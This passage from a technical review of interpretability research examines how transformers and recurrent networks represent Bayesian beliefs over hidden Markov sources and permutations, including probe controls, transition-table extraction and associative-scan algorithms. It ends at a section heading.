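Removing one attention head in the first layer damaged the bijection predictions more than removing any other head. In deeper layers, attention concentrated on the hypotheses that were still possible. These findings support the idea that attention selects evidence, at least in that task.

The authors also argue that the first layer distinguishes hypotheses by giving them nearly perpendicular keys, the vectors that attention matches against. They report that the average absolute cosine between keys, which is zero for perpendicular vectors, was 0.052 in the bijection network, against 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But the third paper's formula for the random value, $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ in $d$ dimensions, gives 0.058 for 192 dimensions. By that standard, the average for the learned keys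 is only about a tenth lower than for random vectors.

To test the feed-forward layers, the researchers fitted linear probes to predict the exact entropy from the residual stream just before each part of a layer, then applied the same probes just after it. The probes' errors fell most across the feed-forward layers. This shows that these layers make uncertainty easier to read, but not that they multiply a belief by a matrix and rescale it. In the paper's other main test, the researchers removed whole layers from the bijection network, which raised the error more than tenfold. Because they removed the attention and feed-forward parts together, this test can't show which of them does the updating.

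Most of this evidence comes from the bijection task, in which the hidden mapping never changes. In the HMM task, the state can change between tokens, and the paper doesn't trace how the network accounts for these changes.

The results for Mamba also complicate the link between geometry and accuracy. Mamba did better than the transformer in the comparison, but a linear probe explained only 40 percent of the variation in entropy. Its last layer did have five clusters of activations, one for each hidden state. These clusters are not very surprising, because a network that has to output probabilities for five states needs activations that separate those states, however it computes the probabilities.

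### How training might produce the geometry

In the second paper, Agarwal and colleagues derive how training changes a single attention head. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ the resulting attention weight, and $v_j$ the value vector at $j$. Let $u_i$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the head's output at $i$, so that moving the output against $u_i$ reduces the loss. Then

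$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}=\alpha_{ij}\Big(u_i^{\top}v_j-\sum_k\alpha_{ik}\,u_i^{\top}v_k\Big),\qquad \Delta v_j=-\eta\sum_i\alpha_{ij}u_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. By the first formula, a position gains attention if its value vector reduces the loss more than the average one does. By the second, each value vector moves in the direction that helps the positions attending to it, in proportion to their attention. The two effects reinforce each other, so different value vectors come to serve different positions.

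Agarwal and colleagues compare this to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to groups and moving the groups' centres. They present it as an analogy and don't prove that attention optimises the same kind of objective. The analogy may explain why, in the first paper, attention patterns settled early in training while the value vectors kept improving.

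The accompanying simulation is less convincing. A single head had to predict a sequence drawn from eight symbols, where each symbol repeated the previous one with probability 0.3. Assigning equal probability to all eight symbols gives an average loss of $\ln 8$, about 2.079, and the theoretical minimum is 1.829. Ordinary gradient descent ended at 2.058, so it had learned almost nothing. A version with a higher learning rate for the value vectors reached 1.970, which is less than half the distance from 2.079 to the minimum. The paper treats both results as approaching the minimum.

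The derivation covers one head without a residual stream, and nothing in it is specific to Bayes' rule. The authors conjecture that what matters is "content-based" routing, which they define to exclude attention that depends only on position. Piotrowski and colleagues studied one-layer networks that produced the Mess3 fractal even though their attention weights depended almost entirely on distance. These networks are a counterexample to the conjecture for at least some belief geometries.

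### Signs of the same geometry in larger models

In the third paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for similar patterns in language models with up to 16 billion parameters, and in the larger Mixtral. Nobody knows the exact posterior for ordinary text, so they examined the geometry instead. In most of the models, the value vectors in the last layer varied mainly along a few directions, and more so when all the prompts were about mathematics. In the three models where they tested this, position along the main direction correlated with the uncertainty of the next-token prediction, with coefficients between 0.14 and 0.59 in absolute value.

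They also count nearly perpendicular keys among the features that persist. The keys' average cosines ranged from 0.034 to 0.18 in the trained models, well below the 0.35 to 0.45 measured at the start of training in models with public checkpoints from that stage. The paper gives 0.02 to 0.04 for random vectors of the relevant size. Training therefore made the keys more perpendicular than they had been, but in most cases less so than random vectors.

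Signs of step-by-step refinement depended much more on the architecture. The researchers measured how much attention narrowed from the first layer to the last, using the entropy of the attention weights. Entropy fell by 86 percent in Phi-2 and 82 percent in the smaller Pythia model, which both use standard attention. It fell by 31 percent in a Llama model whose heads share keys and values, by 20 to 30 percent in the Mistral family, and by only 5 percent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses keys and values into a narrow bottleneck. In an older DeepSeek model with standard attention, it fell by 51 percent. The researchers attribute the difference between the DeepSeek models to the bottleneck, although the newer one also routes tokens through separate expert networks. They caution that narrowing attention is only one way to refine a belief, so a model without it could still be updating.

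In a more direct test, Agarwal and colleagues gave five of the models prompts with up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", and compared the models' uncertainty with an exact calculation for a simple statistical model of the labels. The average error was between 0.23 and 0.44 bits for four of them and 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. As the number of examples grew, the activations moved along the main direction in the first four models but not in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, even though its value vectors had the same kind of low-dimensional structure.

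The researchers then removed the direction associated with uncertainty from five layers of the smaller Pythia model. The correlation between that direction and the model's uncertainty dropped from 0.27 to 0.07, but the model's match with the exact calculation changed by less than 1 percent. They concluded that this geometry is a "representational trace" of the inference rather than what performs it.

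## Recovering a transition table from activations

One way to look for transitions inside a network is to sort its activations into a few groups and count how often one group follows another. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests this method on small transformers trained on HMMs, where the true transition table is known. This small, single-author study used five training runs per setting. An October 2026 revision replaced the design and main results of the May version, and all the figures here come from the revision.

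### Clustering and counting

Each source has four hidden states and six tokens. The transition probabilities stay fixed, while the emission probabilities come in easy, medium and hard versions. In the easy version, two of the states emit their most likely token 78 percent of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any token more than 25 percent of the time, so a single token carries little information about the state. The medium version lies between them.

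Abdullah X trained two-layer transformers on these sources and sorted their activations into four clusters with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that each activation lies close to one of them. He used calibration sequences with known hidden states to match each cluster to a state. He then counted the moves between clusters on held-out sequences and divided each row of counts by its total to get an estimated transition table $\hat T$.

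To compare $\hat T$ with the true table $T$, he used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the four rows. For row $i$ it is

$$D_i=\sum_j T_{ij}\log\frac{T_{ij}}{\hat T_{ij}},$$

which is zero only if the two rows are identical. For example, a row of Mess3's transition matrix at $x=0.15$ is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). An estimate of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) would score 0.022, and an estimate of one third for each state would score 0.280. For the four-state source, a table with a quarter in every entry would score 0.367.

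| Divergence from the true table | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Last four tokens, no network | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |

In the easy version, the trained networks score clearly better than the shuffled labels, but an untrained transformer with random weights does almost as well. This is probably because its residual stream already contains the latest token. That token alone identifies the state that emitted it at least 66 percent of the time, so clusters of token encodings behave much like clusters of states. Training has a clear effect only in the medium version, where the effect is about 0.05 and appears in all five runs. In the hard version, the trained networks score no better than a flat table.

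Abdullah X later repeated the experiment with a second set of transition probabilities. The divergence again rose as the states became harder to observe, from 0.158 to 0.324 to 0.466. Clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations didn't help.

The result for the hard version is difficult to interpret because the networks may not have learned much. All of them came within 0.02 nats per token of the exact Bayesian predictor's loss (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). But if the four states are equally common, even knowing the hidden state exactly would reduce the loss in the hard version by only about 0.017 nats per token compared with using overall token frequencies alone. A network that had learned only those frequencies would therefore also have come within 0.02 nats of the Bayesian predictor.

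### What the controls do to probe evidence

Abdullah X also trained linear probes to predict the exact beliefs. The probes worked about as well on an untrained transformer, or on a plain record of the last four tokens, as they did on a trained transformer.

Random attention weights still mix earlier tokens into the residual stream, and a regression can pick out a useful combination. Four tokens are often enough because recent tokens largely determine the belief. In Mess3 at $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, if two observers start with different beliefs and see the same four tokens, at most 18 percent of their initial disagreement remains. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) also proves that if one observer reads only the last few tokens and another reads all of them, their predictions differ by no more than their beliefs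 do.

A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that training produced a belief representation, unless it clearly beats both controls. Some of the earlier results hold up reasonably well by this standard. Shai and colleagues saw the fit improve during training, and Riechers and colleagues found that random networks and a three-token window both fitted poorly. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers and recurrent networks to within 0.0005 nats of the best possible loss, forty times closer than Abdullah X required. Probes decoded beliefs from these networks better than from untrained ones or from the last eight tokens. The two studies used different sources and networks, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast comes from longer training.

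Whether a probe is fitted with a penalty on large weights also matters. In the experiment by Emneby and colleagues described earlier, the least-squares probe failed to steer the network but read beliefs from held-out contexts about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe. They recommend using a penalty and choosing its size by intervention. Li and colleagues use no penalty, because one can make a small signal look absent. When they shrank part of an exact belief representation to 3 percent of its size, the least-squares $R^2$ for that part stayed at 0.954 while the ridge $R^2$ fell to 0.139. The two recommendations are compatible because an unpenalised probe is better for testing whether information is present, and a penalised one, checked by intervention, is better for finding the directions that the network uses.

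The four-token record is good enough for decoding beliefs but gives by far the worst transition tables. This is probably because a probe can give more weight to recent tokens, whereas k-means groups the records by overall similarity and may let an old token count as much as a new one.

### Swapping and forcing states

To test whether the clusters matter to the network's output, Abdullah X replaced an activation with one from another context. If they do matter, the output should hardly change when the two contexts have the same state, and change more when the states differ. The average change, measured by KL divergence, was 0.009 for the same state and 0.236 for different states in the easy version, 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium one, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard one, which he calls a small effect.

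He then replaced activations with the centre of a cluster and compared the output with the exact emission probabilities of a target state.

| Divergence from the target state's emissions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Centre of the matching cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Centre of a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, only the matching centre brings the output closer to the target. In the hard version, both centres do so equally well, so the improvement doesn't depend on which state the centre represents. A centre averages many activations, so it probably produces a generic prediction. Predicting the overall token frequencies would score about 0.017 here.

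Another problem with forcing, which Abdullah X acknowledges, is that the average of many activations may be unlike any the network normally produces. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the language model Llama-3.2. When the model read numbers drawn from a normal distribution, its activations for different means lay along a curve. Moving activations in a straight line from the centre for a mean of 300 towards the centre for 700 made the model's predictions pass through a mean of 500 with far too large a spread. Following the curve largely avoided this. The swaps are safer in this respect because every donor activation comes from a real context.

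These interventions show that the clusters correspond to different predictions. They don't show that a network uses its current cluster to compute the next one, because they change activations at only one place and measure the effect on the predictions, not on the next state.

### Four boxes for a continuum of beliefs

A more basic limitation is that the table records moves between groups of activations, while the benchmark compares them with moves between hidden states. Even an ideal observer would fail this test. In Mess3 with $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, the most likely state always matches the latest token, apart from ties in the limit. Three clusters, one for each corner of the triangle, would therefore sort exact beliefs by their latest token. The table of moves between clusters would be the table of which token follows which, with rows like (0.392, 0.304, 0.304). The divergence of this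 row from the true row (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) is 0.194.

Such a table can still distinguish Mess3 from rotated Mess3, because in the rotated source 0.392 would be the probability of moving to the next corner, not of staying in the same one. But counting tokens gives the same table, and the table leaves out each belief's position within its corner, where the evidence of updating would be.

Abdullah X's figures suggest that the four-state beliefs are similarly hard to divide into states. The most likely state under the exact belief matched the true state only 55.7, 51.7 and 38.0 percent of the time in the three versions. (These figures must refer to the state about to emit the next token, since the latest token alone identifies the state that emitted it more than 55.7 percent of the time.) The clusters matched the true state 49.1, 43.2 and 29.1 percent of the time. The method also requires the experimenter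 to give k-means the number of states and to use the true states to name the clusters.

Keeping track of the token would be an obvious improvement. Researchers have long extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks this way. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) describes a version that makes 20 clusters and, for each cluster and token, takes a majority vote on which cluster comes next. The vote is necessary because the same cluster and token can lead to different clusters, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) tries to resolve such conflicts by splitting states.

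Splitting makes sense if the network imitates a machine with finitely many states, but it can mislead for Mess3, which has infinitely many beliefs. Suppose nine clusters followed the nine smaller copies in the fractal. Each cluster would correspond to the last two tokens, and each token would lead from a given cluster to exactly one next cluster. The resulting machine would have no conflicts, but it would describe a predictor that uses only the last two tokens, even if the network tracked the exact belief.

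More clusters would make the table more accurate without showing how the network computes its states. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) illustrates the problem with three simulated systems, two linear and one nonlinear, that have different dynamics but follow the same average path when their inputs and noise are suitably chosen. The table shows even less about how a transformer computes its states, since attention can compute each one directly from the earlier tokens, as in the circuit that Piotrowski and colleagues found.

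### Fitting a continuous map

An alternative is to fit the update itself. Let $\hat\eta_t$ be the belief that a probe decodes after $t$ tokens, and let $x$ be the next token. For each token one would look for a matrix $A^{(x)}$ such that

$$\hat\eta_{t+1}\approx\frac{\hat\eta_t A^{(x)}}{\hat\eta_t A^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

and compare it with the source's own $T^{(x)}$. This needs no clusters, and it keeps both the token and the exact position in the triangle.

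However, if the probe was fitted to exact beliefs and fits them well, the decoded beliefs will follow Bayes' rule because the labels did. The network's errors would be more informative. Suppose that after a 0 in Mess3 the decoded belief is (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) instead of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and a second 0 arrives. A network that updated its own belief would move to about (0.713, 0.144, 0.144), while one that computed the belief from scratch could reach the correct (0.735, 0.133, 0.133). Even this comparison isn't decisive, because the same early token could cause errors at both positions.

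One can also fit a map directly to the activations. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) fits a map of the form "next state = $A$ × state + $B$ × input" to a kind of recurrent network. That form can express the constrained update, which only shrinks and adds, but not the exact Bayesian one. A weighted automaton is closer to the exact update because it multiplies its state by a separate matrix for each token. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) extracts such automata, but again from recurrent networks.

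Several studies of transformers fit other kinds of transition. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits one linear map from each layer to the next. Its average error is 18 percent, compared with 24.5 percent when assuming that nothing changes between layers. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) fits maps from sentence to sentence in a language model, where there are no exact beliefs to compare against. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) builds a transition matrix from a transformer's predictions and finds that its leading eigenvalues closely match those of the true system, but this matrix describes the transformer's outputs, not its activations.

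*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) is the closest case. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to recognise regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite-state machine can check. They then trained a recurrent network, which maps each state and token to a next state, to reproduce the transformer's final representation of each string, and extracted a finite-state machine from the recurrent network. For the languages that the transformer had learned perfectly, this machine always agreed with the transformer. But they point out that the transformer has no real "representation transition" and call the recurrent network's version a simulation.

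Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that the extracted machine reflects the states of the added recurrent network, not the transformer's. They argue that a transformer imitates the function from a whole string to a state, so the recurrent network is unnecessary. They extracted machines directly from one-layer transformers and recovered the exact target in 17 of 18 runs across six languages.

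No published study appears to have fitted a map from a belief and a token to the next belief in a transformer trained only on next-token prediction over sequences from an HMM. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) instead train a transformer so that its states follow such a map, which next-token training alone doesn't guarantee.

### Changing a belief and following it forward

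Li and colleagues tested the transitions by intervention. Their sources have a two-part hidden state. They took pairs of contexts that led to the same belief about the first part but different beliefs about the second, and swapped the component of the network's state that encoded the second part. They then gave the network more input and compared the change in its later predictions with the change in those of an exact Bayesian observer whose belief had undergone the same swap.

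In a GRU, a type of recurrent network, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.04 at every distance tested, so the network was carrying the altered belief forward much as Bayes' rule requires. One aspect of that belief affects only tokens after the next one. After fine-tuning on a task that didn't need this aspect, the network almost stopped using it. The effect of exchanging it fell to 1 percent of its earlier value, although a probe could still recover about half of the information.

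The test is harder to run on a transformer, where changing one layer or position has little lasting effect because the others restore the original information. Li and colleagues therefore swapped the component in every layer and at every position up to the chosen one. Even then, the effect two tokens later was only 0.37 to 0.77 times the Bayesian one. They attribute this shortfall to the transformer recomputing part of the belief from the original tokens.

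## Two algorithms that track the same permutation

Identifying how a network computes beliefs is hard because approximate methods can come close to the right answer and recent tokens matter most. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a task without these complications. A sequence of moves rearranges a few objects, and a language model has to give their order after each move. The objects always start in the same order and the model receives every move, so the state is never uncertain. The first move matters as much as the last, so a predictor that uses only recent moves will fail.

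### A shuffle of three objects

Suppose three objects start in the order A B C and go through four moves.

| Move | Order afterwards | Swaps in the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap the first two objects | B A C | 1 |
| 2. Bring the last object to the front | C B A | 2 |
| 3. Swap the last two objects | C A B | 1 |
| 4. Swap the first two objects | A C B | 1 |

The moves refer to positions, not to particular objects, so one can combine them without knowing the order of the objects. Moves 1 and 2 together exchange the first and last objects. Moves 3 and 4 together bring the last object to the front. Applying these two combined moves to A B C gives C B A and then A C B, the same result as before. This property is associativity, which means that the grouping of the moves doesn't matter as long as their sequence stays the same.

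A shortcut gives part of the answer. Any rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, which is its parity. The four moves contain five swaps, so the final order must be one of the three odd ones (B A C, C B A or A C B). Finding the parity only requires counting swaps, so the order of the moves doesn't matter.

### Four candidate algorithms

Li, Guo and Andreas set out four ways a transformer might solve the task.

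| Algorithm | What the layers do | Layers for 100 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Each layer applies one more move to the current order | 99 |
| Parallel | A fixed number of layers combines all the moves | The same for any length |
| Associative scan | Each layer joins neighbouring blocks of moves, doubling their length | 7 |
| Parity-assisted scan | Early layers find the parity, and a scan finds the rest | 7, plus a few for the parity |

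The step-by-step algorithm corresponds to applying Bayes' rule one token at a time. In the associative scan, the vector at each position represents the combined effect of two moves after the first layer, four after the second and eight after the third. It represents the order of the objects only once those moves reach back to the start of the sequence.

For three objects, a parallel algorithm can track the parity and count cyclic shifts modulo 3, reversing a shift's direction when the parity requires it. For five objects, complexity theorists widely believe that no network of fixed depth and reasonable size can track the permutation for sequences of every length.

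### Telling the algorithms apart

The main experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on general text. Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 moves, for three objects and for five, and used 90 percent of them to fine-tune the model. Some fine-tuned models showed signs of an associative scan and others of a parity-assisted scan, even when the runs differed only in the order of the training data. The researchers found no evidence of the step-by-step or fully parallel algorithms. The step-by-step algorithm's absence on long sequences is expected, because with 12 layers it could only have handled about the first 13 moves.

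The first evidence came from linear probes. The number of moves after which a probe could read the correct order would grow by one with each layer if a model worked step by step, but would double with each layer in a scan. In all the models, probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected for a scan. Parity probes distinguished the two kinds of model. In the parity-assisted models, parity was readable from early or middle layers, well before the full order. For three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third, as expected if only the parity were known.

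The researchers used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. They ran a model on one of two sequences that differed only in their first move, and replaced its activations from the first position up to a chosen one with those from the other sequence. The stretch they had to replace to change the final answer grew exponentially with depth, because information about the first move had already spread to later positions. In parity-assisted models, this pattern appeared alone only when the two final orders had the same parity. When the parities differed, patching also showed that early layers computed the parity of the whole sequence at once.

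Accuracy at different sequence lengths was a third sign of which algorithm a model used. In associative models, accuracy on the order and on the parity fell below 98 percent at the same length. Parity-assisted models stayed accurate on the parity at longer lengths than on the order. The associative models generally handled longer sequences better.

The attention patterns differed too. Li, Guo and Andreas scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd moves than to even ones. The highest scores in the parity-assisted models were 90.1 percent for three objects and 83.6 percent for five, compared with 3.3 and 5.9 percent in the associative models. Attention in the associative models formed a tree, with later layers connecting positions further apart. The tree had redundant and crossing branches, and they suspect this is because several trees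 overlap.

A probe on the last layer alone could have missed the difference between the algorithms. Some associative models also encoded parity linearly there, since parity is a property of the finished answer. The algorithms differed in when parity appeared and whether it appeared before the order. The researchers caution that these signs are "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms they describe. In particular, they don't know exactly how the parity-assisted models compute the part of the answer that parity doesn't determine.

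### Steering the choice

Architecture and initial weights affected which algorithm a model learned much more than its size did. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had first been trained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative scan if they had prior training and the parity-assisted scan if they started from random weights.

Li, Guo and Andreas also influenced which algorithm a model learned by adding a training stage. When they first trained models to predict only the parity, models with random initial weights went on to learn the parity-assisted scan, and pretrained Pythia models switched to it from the associative scan. To favour the associative scan instead, they first trained models from scratch to predict the next token in artificial documents made of three-object moves, with each document favouring certain moves. All these models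 then learned the associative scan. Documents of uniformly random moves made no difference, so the effect came from the structure of the documents and not just from extra training.

Training on short sequences first didn't reliably control which algorithm a model learned. Five GPT-2 models were trained on sequences of 10 moves, then 25, 50 and 100. All five succeeded at 25 moves, but two later learned the associative scan and three the parity-assisted scan. The difference became visible only at 50 moves, so a test on shorter sequences would have shown five equally good models and no sign that they were developing different algorithms.

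### Shortcuts to automata

The scan came from earlier theoretical work by Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022). In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, they studied machines with finitely many states, in which each input determines the next state from the current one. They define a shortcut as a network that reproduces such a machine and whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. They proved that a transformer can always do this with logarithmic depth by combining the inputs' effects in pairs. A fixed depth is enough for a large class of machines.

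They also trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 such machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy. The networks did much worse on longer sequences and on unusual inputs. For example, a network trained to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even made more mistakes when that count was rare in its training data. This would happen if the network counted the 1s and then looked up whether the count was odd. An LSTM made no mistakes in the same tests.

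A more recent study found transformers that learned to track parity but little else about the order. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a four-layer transformer to track the order of four objects, which has 24 possibilities. After five million training updates, its answers were reliable only for the first nine moves. From move 17 to move 100, it got the parity right 99.67 percent of the time, but in those cases it got the exact order right only 8.28 percent of the time. Guessing among the 12 orders with the right parity would do about as well, at 8.33 percent. Depth may explain part of the contrast with Pythia, since a pairwise scan through four layers covers only 16 moves.

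Zhang and Li also worked out which kinds of partial knowledge each algorithm can use. An observer who tracks only the location of object A can update it one move at a time, because each move determines where A goes next. This fails when the algorithm combines blocks of moves in pairs. If each block's summary records only where the block sends the object in the first position, and the first block has sent A to the third, the second block's summary doesn't include where A goes next. Parity works with both algorithms, because adding the parities of two blocks gives the parity of the combined block.

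In their survey of standard transformers, Zhang and Li found only partial knowledge that can be combined in pairs, while recurrent networks also went through stages in which they tracked only some of the objects. All six networks trained on the 60 even rearrangements of five objects went through a stage where they knew the locations of two objects, which left three possible orders. Zhang and Li then replaced a small part of one such network's state, three to seven dimensions, with the same part from a different sequence. Over the next 50 moves, 90.0 to 99.9 percent of predictions followed the transplanted locations. These networks were therefore carrying a state forward and updating it. Zhang and Li describe the contrast between transformers and recurrent networks as an observation about the networks they trained, not a limit on what transformers can do.

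### Objects in ordinary sentences

Pretrained language models seem to use another method to track moving objects described in text. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and a question about one box. Probes on CodeLlama-13B identified whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90 percent accuracy, where chance was about 50. They identified which box held each mentioned object with less than 30 percent accuracy, where chance was about 12. If the model applied the instructions one after another, the box's earlier contents would appear in earlier layers, but they did not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once it reaches the question.

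Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found something similar when models were told to swap the contents of two boxes. The models kept the original pairing of boxes and objects and applied the swap only when looking up the answer. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for a correct answer 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for random sets of the same size.

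These models had to answer a question about one box, while the models Li, Guo and Andreas studied had to report the whole order after every move, so different methods suit the two tasks. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects in the text also reduces the need for step-by-step tracking.

### Multiplying Bayesian updates in pairs

The same kind of scan can compute exact beliefs by multiplying update matrices in pairs, as described earlier. A move is a special case of an update matrix, with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, like the matrix $P$ in rotated Mess3.

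Take the context 0 0 0 1 in Mess3, at $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. One part of the network could multiply the matrices for the first two tokens while another multiplied those for the last two. The second product is

$$T^{(0)}T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.0606&0.0531&0.0177\\0.0177&0.0696&0.0111\\0.0177&0.0333&0.0232\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying the first product to the starting belief gives (0.0960, 0.0173, 0.0173). Multiplying this vector by the matrix above gives about (0.00643, 0.00688, 0.00229). The entries sum to 0.0156, the probability of the whole context, and dividing by that sum gives (0.412, 0.441, 0.147), the same belief that updating one token at a time produces. Rescaling once at the end is enough because skipping the earlier rescalings only multiplies all three entries by the same constant, which the final division cancels.

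The intermediate results of this method are matrices rather than beliefs. The pair 0 1 leads from the centre to (0.316, 0.513, 0.171), but to combine the pair with whatever came before, the network needs its effect on every starting belief, not just the centre. Like the location of a single object, a belief is enough for updating one step at a time but not, in general, for combining blocks. For a three-state source, two numbers specify a belief, while a block's matrix requires eight, apart from its overall scale. A probe for beliefs alone could therefore miss the intermediate steps of a scan.

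Hassan, Särkkä and García-Fernández (2021), in *Temporal Parallelization of Inference in Hidden Markov Models*, used the associative form to speed up HMM inference on graphics processors. The number of successive steps grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, proved that a transformer can do the multiplication in $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers for $n$ tokens, followed by a feed-forward network for the rescaling. Their construction needs numerical precision that grows with sequence length, because the entries keep shrinking. For example, a typical sequence of 100 Mess3 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-47}$. Rescaling each block along the way would keep the numbers manageable without changing the answer.

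Li, Guo and Andreas did not study uncertain states, so any conclusion from their work about how trained networks compute beliefs is an inference. They found that networks trained on the same task can reach the same states by two different algorithms, neither of which updates the state one step at a time. It is reasonable to expect the same variety in networks that track beliefs, but not necessarily the same two algorithms. A permutation never loses information about early moves, whereas an observer of Mess3 soon forgets early tokens, so a scan is less necessary. The one-layer network described earlier uses a weighted sum of separate contributions instead.

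Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. They trained transformers with one to seven layers on sequences of up to 120 tokens. For randomly chosen HMMs, which forget quickly, the number of layers needed to track beliefs accurately didn't depend on sequence length. For most of the sources that forget slowly or not at all, the length a network could handle grew at least exponentially with its depth, as expected for a scan. In these tasks, the networks were trained directly on the correct beliefs or states. When they had to learn one slow-forgetting source from next-token prediction alone, all the transformers failed, even on short sequences, while a single-layer recurrent network succeeded.

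## Pretrained language models reading hidden Markov sequences

Most of the networks described so far were trained on sequences from the kind of source they later had to predict, whereas a pretrained language model has learned mainly from ordinary text. To continue a string of letters from an unfamiliar HMM, it has to use the string to estimate the source's probabilities and infer the current hidden state. Its weights don't change during this process, called in-context learning, so everything it learns about the source has to be in its activations.

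*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on 234 HMM settings with 2 to 64 hidden states. When a source was fairly predictable and its past soon had little effect on its future, the models' accuracy came close to that of an algorithm given the source's true probabilities. The models also learned faster and more reliably than standard methods for fitting an HMM to a sequence. Based on theory and the models' outputs, Dai and colleagues suggested that the models might be doing something like spectral learning, the method described earlier that builds update matrices from counts of token pairs and triples. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), from the same group, compared more algorithms and looked for them inside the models.

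### Five ways to predict the next token

The researchers tested 12 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. Each hidden Markov source had four hidden states and an alphabet of two, four or eight tokens. The 75 settings also differed in how predictable the next state was and how much each token revealed about the state. For each setting, the researchers generated 4,096 sequences and compared the models' next-token probabilities with those of five kinds of algorithm, at context lengths from 4 to 4,096 tokens.

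| Algorithm | What it learns from the prompt | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact filtering | Nothing, since it starts with the true probabilities | Applies Bayes' rule token by token |
| Baum–Welch | The source's probabilities | Applies Bayes' rule with its estimates |
| Spectral | Update matrices, from counts of single tokens, pairs and triples | Updates a vector token by token |
| Linear finite-window | The effect of each token at each distance | Adds the effects of the last $n$ tokens |
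| Non-linear finite-window | What tends to follow each string of $n$ tokens | Looks up the last $n$ tokens |

Baum–Welch starts from a guess about the source's probabilities, uses it to estimate which states the source passed through, re-estimates the probabilities from those states, and repeats. The finite-window methods do without hidden states. Let $u_{t-j}$ be a vector with a 1 in the slot for the token seen $j$ steps ago and zeros elsewhere. The linear version then predicts

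$$\hat q_{t+1}=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}W_j\,u_{t-j},$$

where the matrix $W_j$ holds the effects of tokens $j$ steps back. The effects simply add up, so a token's effect can't depend on its neighbours. The non-linear version removes this restriction by keeping a separate prediction for every possible string of $n$ tokens, like a table of what followed that string earlier in the prompt. With eight tokens and a window of four, there are 4,096 such strings, so even the longest prompt contains each one only about once on average. The linear version has just 32 combinations of token and distance to learn.

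Different predictors can make similar predictions on Mess3. The table below gives the probability that the next token is a 0, at $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, for predictors that have learned the best values for their windows.

| Context | Exact | Table, last two tokens | Linear, last two tokens | Latest token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.392 |
| 0 0 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.417 | 0.392 |
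| 0 0 0 | 0.433 | 0.422 | 0.417 | 0.392 |

The two-token table is exact when the context has only two tokens. In longer contexts, the right prediction also depends on the belief just before the window, which varies with the context, so a fixed table can only approximate it. The Cornell group proves that a table can always give the exact prediction, but the table entries in that proof contain this earlier belief, so they must change with the context.

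### What the models' outputs ruled out

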